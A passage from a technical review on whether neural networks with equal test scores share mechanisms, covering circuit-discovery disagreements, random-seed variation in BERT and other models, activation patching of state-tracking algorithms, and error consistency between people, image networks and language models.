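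Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and the circuits agreed in their behaviour barely more often than chance predicts (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). The most common type of circuit, at 41%, was large and in the early layers. The next most common, at 28%, was small and in the late layers. Mahale presents the low agreement in behaviour as a reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, since interchangeable circuits should behave alike.

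The reply is only partly convincing, because many of these circuits may not do the task. About a third consist of ten connections, out of 32,491 in the model, while others have as many as 10,000. Even if a ten-connection circuit lies entirely inside one with 10,000, their overlap is only 0.1%. Just over half of the circuits also qualified under a measure of how much damage their removal causes. Only 13 of 3,960 candidates failed that measure, whereas 78% failed a measure of how well a circuit works alone. A model may depend heavily on a few connections that cannot do the task alone, and two such fragments of one mechanism need not behave alike. In the four larger Pythia models, by contrast, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

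In the more informative comparison, among circuits of equal size, the conclusion about which layers matter still changed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The search therefore finds real structure, but the researcher's settings still affect where that structure appears to be. Mahale tested only one model on one task.

### Task, metric or granularity

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Rai and colleagues | Mahale |
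|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Frequency of the words | Form and difficulty of the task | Researcher's settings |
| Measure of success | Share of right answers | Lead of the right answer in logits | Four different measures |
| Parts selected | Connections | Connections | Connections |

All three studies select individual connections, so granularity does not explain the conflict. Granularity could mislead someone who compares them with other research, though, because most circuit studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose from 12% to about 97%. At that level, an incomplete circuit looks almost perfect and differences between circuits disappear.

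The metric explains some of the difference. Suppose the full model gives the right answer a lead of 4 logits over the wrong one, and an empty circuit gives it no lead. A circuit that gives it a lead of 1 logit scores only 0.25 on Rai and colleagues' measure, but it is right every time unless a third answer scores higher. Averages can also hide failures. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands of words were right 92.1% of the time on common words, but circuits found on common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues might have counted some of these pairs as one-way transfers. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. That explanation cannot apply to Rai and colleagues' circuits, which all contain the same share of the model's connections.

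Differences between tasks explain most of the conflict between these two studies. Completing a repeated sequence is close to the copying task, on which all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred both ways, in three models and under their stricter measure. The failures in both directions all came from naming the recipient and finding the object in a box, where a new variant can require different steps. In copying, replacing common words with rare ones leaves the steps unchanged. The two findings are therefore compatible, because one mechanism can yield many circuits and a task can involve several mechanisms. Mahale's result instead comes mainly from the mixture of circuit sizes and success measures.

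### Evidence for a different mechanism

To show that a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of input, researchers first need to repeat the search on each kind. The results for the two kinds are evidence of different mechanisms only if they differ more than repeated searches on the same kind do. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion weights or more, and keeping only the connections found in most of the searches.

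Each circuit must then be able to do the task on its own inputs, and at least one, preferably both, must fail on the other's inputs. Measuring the overlap between circuits can't replace this transfer test. Circuits from different bands in Pythia-1.4B shared only 37% of their connections but on average worked almost as well on each other's bands as on their own, while Rai and colleagues' seven clearest transfer failures had a median overlap of 45%.

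Researchers should also run the same procedure on a control whose mechanisms are known to differ from evidence independent of that procedure. Rai and colleagues' pairs of unrelated tasks are a weak control because their evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms was that the circuits did not transfer. In the two-rule networks, removing heads and MLPs provided independent evidence that the mechanisms differed.

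These transfer tests work only inside one network. A connection in GPT-J has no counterpart in Llama 3, so researchers can't move a circuit from one to the other. To compare two networks, they can repeat the search in each, discard findings that don't recur, and check whether a single causal model fits both. If no single causal model fits, they still need inputs for which their descriptions of the two networks predict different answers.

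## Equal test scores and different behaviour on new inputs

The most direct way to find such inputs is to train many copies of a model, check that they score alike on the usual test, and then change the questions. The usual questions resemble the training examples (they are in-distribution), while the changed ones differ from those examples in some systematic way (they are out-of-distribution). The copies often differ only in their random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

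### A hundred copies of BERT

In the classic experiment of this kind, McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a particular task, in this case deciding whether one sentence follows from another, as "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". The copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer that gives the answer.

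All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test from the MNLI collection. On average, any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions, and all 100 answered the same 6,526 of the 9,815 questions correctly.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose a shortcut. A model can get many MNLI questions right by checking whether the first sentence contains every word of the second, as it does in the example above. This rule fails when the words are in a different order. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

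When subject and object changed places in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so most copies were following the shortcut and even the best was unreliable. On passive sentences, no copy got more than 4% right. Given "The student was stopped by the doctor", they almost always accepted "The student stopped the doctor". Even the copies that did best on swaps had therefore not learned a general way to work out who did what to whom. A score of 84% gave little reason to expect any particular behaviour on the new sentences (in philosophers' terms, it was not projectible to them).

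### Separate regions of the loss landscape

A spread from 0% to 66% might come from the copies following one strategy to different degrees. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared the weights of the same 100 copies to look for distinct groups.

Every possible setting of a network's weights has a loss, and one can picture the loss as the height of the ground at that point. Training moves the weights downhill, so two trained copies are two low points in this landscape. To see what lies between them, the researchers mixed their weights in varying proportions:

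θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two copies, and α runs from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low for every α, the two copies lie in the same valley, but if it rises in the middle, a ridge separates them.

Juneja and colleagues took the five copies that did best on the word-overlap sentences and the five that did worst. They found large ridges between good and bad copies but not within either set, even though they measured the loss on ordinary MNLI questions. They then sorted the copies into two groups by the ridges between them. A copy's position relative to these groups predicted its accuracy on the overlap sentences far better than the steepness of the loss around it did. They also found such groups in a second task, judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and followed those copies during fine-tuning. Shortcut copies near the border sometimes moved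 into the other group, but those in the middle of their group moved further in, so longer training would probably not have made them abandon the shortcut.

The group that did better on overlap sentences tended towards another shortcut, which was to accept any complete clause taken from the first sentence. This shortcut requires some grammar, but a model using it wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

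A ridge does not prove that two networks have different mechanisms. Renumbering a network's neurons, together with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged, but averaging the renumbered network's weights with the original's can produce a network that performs badly. Juneja and colleagues searched for such renumberings between their copies and found none, which makes sense because the copies all started from the same BERT weights. They acknowledge that the boundary between the groups is gradual and that the groups also differ somewhat in their MNLI scores.

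Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found where in the network the two groups diverge. They joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another and measured accuracy on MNLI. Joins in the early layers had almost no effect on accuracy, whichever copies they used. Joins beyond about three quarters of the way up clearly lowered accuracy when the copies came from different groups, but hardly at all when they came from the same group. So the copies seem to extract similar information from the sentences but differ in how their last layers use it.

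### Two ways to follow a shuffle

The BERT studies sort copies into groups but don't describe the steps either group uses to reach its answers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) describe such steps for a simpler task. A language model reads a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects and has to give their order after each one. The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements each and used 90% of the sequences for training.

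The obvious method, applying the rearrangements one at a time, would take a transformer one layer per step, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so it could apply only about a dozen rearrangements this way.

The associative algorithm avoids this problem because the grouping of rearrangements doesn't affect the result. Combining *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, then combining the two results, gives the same order as applying all four in turn. The first layer can therefore combine neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the second can combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, since 2⁷ is 128.

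The parity-first algorithm (the researchers call it "parity-associative") starts by finding the parity of the whole sequence, which is whether the overall rearrangement is even or odd. A rearrangement is even if it can be made with an even number of two-object swaps, and odd if it takes an odd number. The sequence's parity depends only on how many odd rearrangements it contains, not on their order, so a few early layers can count them all at once. With three cards, an even result must be ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd one must be ACB, BAC or CBA. Parity rules out half of the six orders, and the network chooses among the other three by combining rearrangements in groups as before.

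Li, Guo and Andreas told the algorithms apart by activation patching. They took two sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement and so end in different orders. They ran the second sequence but, at one layer, replaced the activations at the first few positions with those from the first sequence. If the network then gives the first sequence's answer, the replaced positions still hold the information about the first rearrangement that the network needs. With eight rearrangements, the number of positions they would have to replace to get that answer is as follows.

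| Layers completed | One step at a time | Associative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

In a parity-first network, the result depends on whether the final orders of the two sequences have the same parity. If they do, the pattern matches the associative one. If they differ, the last position already holds the parity of the second sequence after the early layers, so replacing earlier positions corrects everything in the answer except its parity, which stays wrong until the last position is replaced too. Averaged over both kinds of pair, a parity-first network has a middle region in which patching only half restores the answer.

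Each trained network showed either the associative pattern or the parity-first one, and which one could vary even when training differed only in the order of the examples. The researchers found no sign of the step-by-step method. Other evidence supported the patching results. A probe could read the parity from early layers in the parity-first networks, but only from the final layer or not at all in the associative ones. The parity-first networks also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd rearrangements. For three objects, the clearest such head favoured odd rearrangements at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the closest match in an associative network.

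Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy collapsed. The associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-first networks did. In an associative network, accuracy on the order and accuracy on its parity fell below 98% at the same length. A parity-first network still got the parity right at lengths where it had begun to get the order wrong, which is what we would expect if it computes the two separately.

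In another experiment, the researchers lengthened the training sequences in stages. After training on sequences of 25, all five networks were perfect at that length. The two that learned the associative algorithm could already handle sequences of 50, but the three that learned the parity-first algorithm could not.

Which algorithm a model learned depended much more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two. Pythia models already trained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-first one. Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm a model learned by training it on another task first. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-first algorithm, including Pythia models that would otherwise have learned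 the associative one. Untrained models always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to continue sequences in which certain rearrangements tended to occur together. Similar training on random sequences had no effect.

In these comparisons, the researchers classified each network by how its accuracy changed with length early in training and did not repeat the full patching analysis. The steering results therefore depend on the assumption that behaviour corresponds to internal pattern as it did in the networks examined more closely. The associative networks also tended to reach a lower loss by the end of training, so the two kinds were not perfectly matched even on familiar lengths. The researchers describe the patching and probing patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm, since the real mechanism is probably more complicated.

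### Predicting behaviour from attention patterns

If a network's internal patterns are linked to its behaviour, researchers might be able to predict how it will treat new inputs by examining it on familiar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets, a task known as Dyck-1. They chose training strings on which two rules give the same answers. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to be properly nested, with each closing bracket matching an earlier opening one.

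| String | Where it occurs | Equal count | Properly nested | Starts with an opening bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Training and usual test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `(())))` | Training and usual test | No | No | Yes |
| `())(()` | New test | Yes | No | Yes |
| `)(()` | New test | Yes | No | No |

All 270 networks reached at least 99% on the usual test. On the new strings, 66 accepted everything, so they were counting, while 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted exactly the strings that started with an opening bracket. That rule would have misclassified half of the incorrect strings in the usual test, so these networks must have handled familiar strings in some other way. The researchers suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. Many networks, especially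 those with three layers, fell between the pure rules, although the researchers regard rule-following as all or nothing.

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues examined its attention heads on familiar strings. The network classifies each string at a marker after the last bracket, so they recorded which positions each head attends to from there. They looked for heads that separate violations, the positions by which more brackets have closed than opened, from all other positions. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the new strings. However, 32% of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had no such head.

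They then tested the prediction on networks they had set aside. They measured how often a method ranks a random nesting network above a random non-nesting one, which is 50% for guessing. Predictions based on the attention heads scored 85%, while predictions based only on the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay scored 95%. But on combinations of depth and weight decay that were not used to fit the predictor, the second method was barely better than guessing, at 54%, while the attention heads still gave 73%.

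The second task was to turn English statements into questions. A network can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules work for "My dog does like the ravens that do dance". For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary produces a question beginning "Doesn't my dog", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Of 79 networks that were perfect on sentences where the two rules agree, 59 had a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary just before the question began. About three quarters of those 59 mostly followed the correct rule on sentences where the two rules differ.

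A head can predict which rule a network follows without helping to carry it out. The researchers tested this by ablation, making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Some bracket networks had heads that attended to violations on the new strings, and ablation made these networks worse at rejecting those strings. Others had heads that attended to violations if the last position was a violation, and to the other positions if it was not. Ablation made these networks better at rejecting unnested strings, so their attention pattern had been interfering with the nesting rule. In the question task, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference.

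The prediction still works because it only requires such heads to be more common in networks that have learned nesting. A falling barometer likewise predicts a storm without causing it. The heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, or they may help on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones.

However, the researchers identified the interfering heads by their behaviour on the new strings, whereas their main prediction used heads sorted by their behaviour on familiar strings. Ablating heads sorted on familiar strings tended to make networks of both types worse at nesting. A quarter of the heads that changed their target on familiar strings attended consistently to violations on the new ones. The conflict between prediction and causal role is therefore less sharp, although heads identified on the new strings were also associated with the nesting rule.

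The same experiment exposes a weakness in ablation tests. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly mattered.

### One mechanism with different settings

When copies match on one test and differ on another, the difference between them affects behaviour, but they may still have the same mechanism. Two thermostats of the same design, one set to 18 degrees and the other to 22, both turn the heating on when the room is at 10 degrees and off when it is at 30. At 20 degrees, only the one set to 22 turns the heating on.

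In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) studied image networks that judge whether two objects are the same. These networks compute a score for each pair and answer "same" if it exceeds a cut-off. Networks trained on coloured shapes or photographs often did no better than chance on black squiggles. A network can give every matching pair a higher score than every non-matching pair and still get half of them wrong, if all the scores fall on the same side of the cut-off. A misplaced cut-off caused some of these failures but not all.

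The ridges between the groups suggest that the BERT copies don't differ only in how readily they answer that a sentence follows. Averaging the weights of two copies that differed only in this way should give a copy with an intermediate cut-off, which would probably still do well on MNLI. The other difference may just be how much the last layers rely on word order. The shuffling networks are better evidence of two mechanisms, because one kind computes the parity separately in its early layers and the other shows no sign of doing so.

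Two networks can also apply the same procedure to information of different quality. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks saw only a code for each city and had to work out their own map. Their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the fine-tuning questions, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The median network got 89% of such questions right. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, depending mainly on the random seed used in the original training rather than the one used in fine-tuning.

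Yang and Park then trained two poor networks to reproduce the internal activations of a good one. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good network's outputs left their accuracy at 7%. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying each city's true coordinates raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates had no effect. The networks may therefore all calculate angles in much the same way from maps of different quality. Yang and Park could not identify which property of a network's map makes it good for calculating angles.

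### Seed variation in larger models

Yang and Park repeated part of their experiment on two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 410 million weights. Each size has ten versions that differ only in their seed. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, cities and countries, the models had to answer questions that combined two facts they had learned separately. The smaller versions they tested got between 21% and 32% of these questions right, and the larger ones got between 30% and 54%. Copying activations from a late layer of a strong version into the weakest small one raised its score from 22% to 40%.

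Such differences may shrink as models get larger. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different random seeds. The probabilities diverged for a period during training, and only the larger models' probabilities became more alike again late in training. Even so, the models agreed less on rare words than on common ones.

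Studies of models with billions of weights have mostly compared benchmark scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5% for three training runs with 3 billion weights, but their grammar test scores differed by up to 1.6 points. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the training data was presented in the same order.

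Seeds can matter in fine-tuning too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the choice of the 1,000 test questions was expected to move scores by 3.4 points either way, and changing only the seed moved them about twice as much. Two models that score the same after one run each may therefore match only by luck.

Stable averages at 3 billion weights don't show that the copies would treat unfamiliar inputs alike, since the 100 BERT copies scored within 1.2 points of each other and still behaved differently on such inputs. To find out, researchers would have to train many copies of a large model and test them on questions where a shortcut fails. Training a large model even once is expensive, and none of these studies ran such a test at a billion weights or more.

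## Comparing which items two systems get wrong

A test like the swapped sentences works only if someone has guessed which shortcut a model might be using. Without guessing, researchers can use results they already have to check whether two systems get the same questions wrong. If two image classifiers mislabel the same ten photographs out of 100, they may be relying on the same features, but if the classifiers have no errors in common, they probably are not. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed the usual measure of this overlap, called error consistency.

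### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate systems agree on most items even if they work quite differently, because both are usually right. Error consistency therefore compares their observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Two systems agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

If the two systems have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and their errors fall independently, the expected agreement is

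c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, calculated from the observed agreement c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Kappa is 0 if the errors overlap as much as chance predicts, 1 if they coincide completely, and negative if they overlap less than chance predicts.

Suppose two systems each get 90 of 100 items right. Their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they share five of their ten errors, both are wrong on 5 items, both are right on 85, and exactly one is wrong on the other 10. The observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

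| Shared errors, out of 10 each | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as a rate of copying. If two systems are equally accurate, kappa is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed overlap, assuming it answered the remaining items independently. In the example, copying 44% of the results gives about 4.4 shared errors, and chance adds about 0.6 on the remaining items, for a total of five.

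If two systems have different accuracies, kappa can't reach 1. For example, if one system is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their agreement can be at most 0.70. The agreement expected by chance is 0.58, so kappa can be at most 0.29.

### People and image networks

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether image networks recognise objects the way people do. They adopted an idea the psychologist David Green proposed in the 1960s, that a theory of perception should predict responses to individual stimuli as well as average responses.

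They used data from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The images included 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The researchers counted the shape as the right answer for these combined images. They gave the same images to 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its developers had presented as the best current model of object recognition in the primate brain.

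| Comparison on cue-conflict images | Kappa |
|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) with people | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 with people | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S with people | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S with ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made almost the same errors as ResNet-50, an ordinary network without feedback connections, and its errors were no closer to people's than ResNet-50's were. The standard networks also resembled one another more than people did on all three kinds of image. The highest value, 0.793, was between two networks of different design, with 121 and 18 layers. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies, and that the networks' strategies are fairly similar to one another.

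Kappa between networks and people is low partly because their accuracy differs. On the cue-conflict images, people were right about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%. Even if people had been right on every image that ResNet-50 got right, kappa would have been only about 0.12, so the observed 0.068 is more than half the maximum possible. For the two people whose scores differed most, 62% and 86%, the maximum was 0.42. Klein and colleagues make the same general criticism of comparisons between people and networks.

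The gap in accuracy is already good evidence that people and the networks use different strategies, since people go by shape on these images and the networks mostly don't. Kappa adds little to that evidence. The comparison between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 is more reliable, because both were right 18% of the time.

Networks that relied more on shape made errors more like people's. As the share of a network's decisions based on shape rose from 21% to 81%, its kappa with people rose from 0.068 to 0.195. Some of this increase probably comes from higher accuracy, because networks that rely more on shape get more of these images right.

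### Newer models and the margin of error

Kappa depends on a small number of errors, so it can change a lot with the choice of images. Klein and colleagues measured this uncertainty with bootstrapping. They drew a new set of trials at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculated kappa. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the original value is.

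Klein and colleagues applied this to a 2021 benchmark in which people and 52 networks had classified images with 17 kinds of distortion. The main finding held up: people agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them. However, the ranking of the networks was unreliable because each network's margin of error overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a well-known ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been second by this measure. Even with 400 trials, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide, roughly the gap between people and machines in the benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per system.

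Recent work still finds that gap for most models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that, on distorted images, people's errors matched other people's errors better than they matched almost any model's. But a few commercial models may now be exceptions. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on tasks from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people group what they see into wholes. They could calculate kappa for only one task, which used 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 study and the original ten people's answers.

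| | Accuracy on silhouettes | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 0.218 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of these had a kappa at least as high as the average kappa between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 and ViT-B/16, an image classifier, differed by only one in the number of images they got right, but their kappas were very different. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether a model made human-like errors.

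Athreya and Malladi describe the top result as parity with people, since its margin of error includes the human value. The test used 80 images, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Silhouettes were also the only kind of image on which more accurate networks were already becoming more similar to people in 2020. The result is still evidence against the idea that machine vision always makes different errors from people. Athreya and Malladi add that human-like behaviour does not imply human-like internal mechanisms.

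### Shared errors without a shared mechanism

Suppose a test has 80 questions so easy that every system gets them right and 20 so obscure that every system has to guess between two options. Two systems with nothing in common will each score about 90%. They will both miss the same five or so obscure questions, since two independent guesses are both wrong a quarter of the time. Their kappa will be 0.44, as in the earlier example, even though their guesses are independent. On the 20 obscure questions alone, their expected and observed agreement are both 0.5, so kappa is 0.

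Athreya and Malladi show why this happens by rewriting kappa as

κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − c_exp)

Here m is 1 when the model gets an item right and 0 when it doesn't, and p is the share of people who get that item right. The covariance Cov(m, p) is high when the model tends to be right on the items that most people get right. Kappa therefore measures whether two systems tend to get the same items wrong. They may do so because they share a mechanism, but a blurred photograph or a wrong label in the answer key would also lead both to be marked wrong on the same item.

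In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) found that this problem affects ImageNet, the most widely used image test of the time. They trained versions of one network, changing one thing in each, such as the architecture, the training method or the order of the images. Each version's kappa with the original network was about 0.7, whatever they changed. A different architecture made hardly more difference than tiny random variations in the chip's calculations during training.

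The researchers then compared 11 networks chosen to be as different as possible. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on another 11.5%. When the researchers removed these "trivial" and "impossible" images, kappa fell sharply, in many cases nearly to zero. They concluded that these images had made the networks seem more alike than they were.

That conclusion depends on why the images are difficult. Meding and colleagues sorted the images by the networks' own results. If all the networks had shared one flawed strategy, the images that strategy gets wrong would have counted as impossible, and removing them would have removed the evidence that the strategy was shared. Some evidence suggests that the difficulty lies in the images themselves. People shown a trivial and an impossible image side by side could tell which one the networks would find easy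 81% of the time. The impossible images also tended to contain several kinds of object or to show an object in an unusual way.

The 100 BERT copies from the word-overlap experiment are a clearer warning because their behaviour on new inputs is known. They agreed often on the ordinary questions, with an average kappa of at least 0.74, but differed widely on the swapped sentences.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that similar errors don't prove a similar strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting procedures that work differently but always produce the same sorted list.

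### Different errors from one mechanism

Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary for a shared strategy, and they say a kappa of zero implies different strategies. That inference holds only if the errors come from the strategy. Suppose two computers run the same column-addition program, but each has a fault that spoils a random 10% of its answers. Both score 90%, but on average they share one error per 100 sums, so kappa is 0 even though the mechanism is identical.

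To interpret a low kappa, researchers need a noise ceiling, which is the highest value they could expect from two systems with the same mechanism. They can estimate it by giving one system the same test twice. If a person's errors on two occasions have a kappa of 0.5, a kappa of 0.44 between that person and a network is close to the ceiling.

Many image networks give the same answer every time they see an image, so repeating the test would show no noise. Researchers can instead retrain the network with different random choices and compare the errors of the two runs. By this standard, the ceiling for ImageNet is the kappa of about 0.7 that Meding and colleagues found between near-identical training runs. Networks with different architectures also reached about 0.7, so researchers could not use kappa on that test to distinguish a change of architecture from a repeat of the training.

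The studies of people used agreement between people as the ceiling. Noise in people's answers lowers that agreement too, so noise alone can't explain why networks agree with people much less. But individuals may use different strategies, which would make the ceiling too low. In the silhouette data, kappa between two people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Athreya and Malladi had compared models with the whole group instead of with one person at a time, so they checked whether this gave the models an advantage. When they compared each person with the other nine in the same way, the average kappa was 0.487, almost the same as the average of 0.489 between pairs of people.

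### More informative comparisons

Kappa ignores which wrong answer a system gives. Two systems that fail to recognise the silhouette of a bear count as agreeing, even if one answers "dog" and the other "oven". *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) describes a similar loss of information when people disagree about the right label. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a model that chooses the second and a model that chooses the third count as equally wrong, although three times as many people chose the second label. A later version of kappa for language models accounts for which answer each system gives.

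Giving the same wrong answer is stronger evidence than failing on the same item, because there are many ways to be wrong. With 16 categories, two systems that both miss an image and choose at random among the 15 wrong labels will agree one time in 15. Athreya and Malladi compared each model's answers with both the correct answer and the most common human answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer for 62 of the 80 silhouettes and the most common human answer for 65. These totals can differ only on images where the most common human answer was wrong, and on those the model gave that answer three more times than the correct one. All four models that reached the human level of kappa showed this tendency, but only by one to three images. A shared mistake may also have an obvious cause in the image, such as a bear whose outline looks like a dog's.

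Researchers can also account for difficulty by estimating how hard each item is from the results of many other systems, then checking whether two systems share more errors than their abilities and the items' difficulty predict. In the example with 20 obscure questions, this method would predict five shared errors, so the five observed would no longer suggest a common mechanism. The other systems need to be varied, because if they all use the mechanism in question, the method will attribute that mechanism's characteristic errors to item difficulty.

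A more direct approach is to choose items on which two strategies give different answers. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) does this for language models with a task based on a board game. The model chooses descriptions from a fixed list so that someone else can pick out a hidden pair of objects. For a grapefruit and a faucet, the size description that fits best is "about the size of a football". But 468 of the study's 1,118 objects are in that size range, compared with only 231 for "about the size of a chicken egg". The egg description fits the pair less well but distinguishes it better from the alternatives. A model that selects the best-fitting description will therefore choose the football, while one that selects the most informative clue will choose the egg.

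Such conflicts can be rare in a random set of items. The two strategies gave different answers on 38% of the items Huynh generated with options about size, but on only 4% of those with options about whether the objects were man-made. Huynh therefore built a set of 1,000 items, half of them conflicts, and calculated how each strategy and random guessing would perform on it.

Huynh scored seven language models by three rules, which gave 21 results. In all 21, the model's choices clearly depended on the item, but in eight, its position between the two strategies was statistically indistinguishable from the random chooser's. Choices that depend on the item are therefore not enough to show that a model follows either strategy.

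### Too few errors to compare

Error consistency becomes less useful as systems improve. If only one system gets everything right, kappa is 0 however many errors the other makes, and if both do, the formula divides by zero. Kappa is also sensitive to single items when errors are rare. Two systems that each get 99% of 1,000 items right make ten errors each. Their kappa is 0.09 if they share one error, 0.19 if they share two and 0.29 if they share three, so a single mislabelled item could account for much of their apparent similarity.

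Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on ordinary photographs. Both scored about 96%, so unequal accuracy was not a concern, but there were few errors to compare and only two people took part. Distorted images used to provide more errors because networks often misclassified them, but *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that models now do better than people on some kinds of distortion.

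Klein and colleagues advise choosing items on which accuracy is about 75%, and not above 90%. How researchers make the items harder also matters. If they blur the images until everyone has to guess, the extra errors will come from the blur and not from the strategies they want to compare.

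## Shared errors among language models

Wrong answers are easier to compare among language models than among image networks, because many of the usual tests are multiple-choice and public leaderboards keep each model's answer to every question. Researchers can use these records to check whether models with similar scores choose the same wrong options, and whether more capable models do so more often.

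### Counting different wrong answers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted error consistency to language models so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They also wanted to use the models' probabilities, which a comparison of top answers ignores. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their probabilities are almost identical but their top answers differ.

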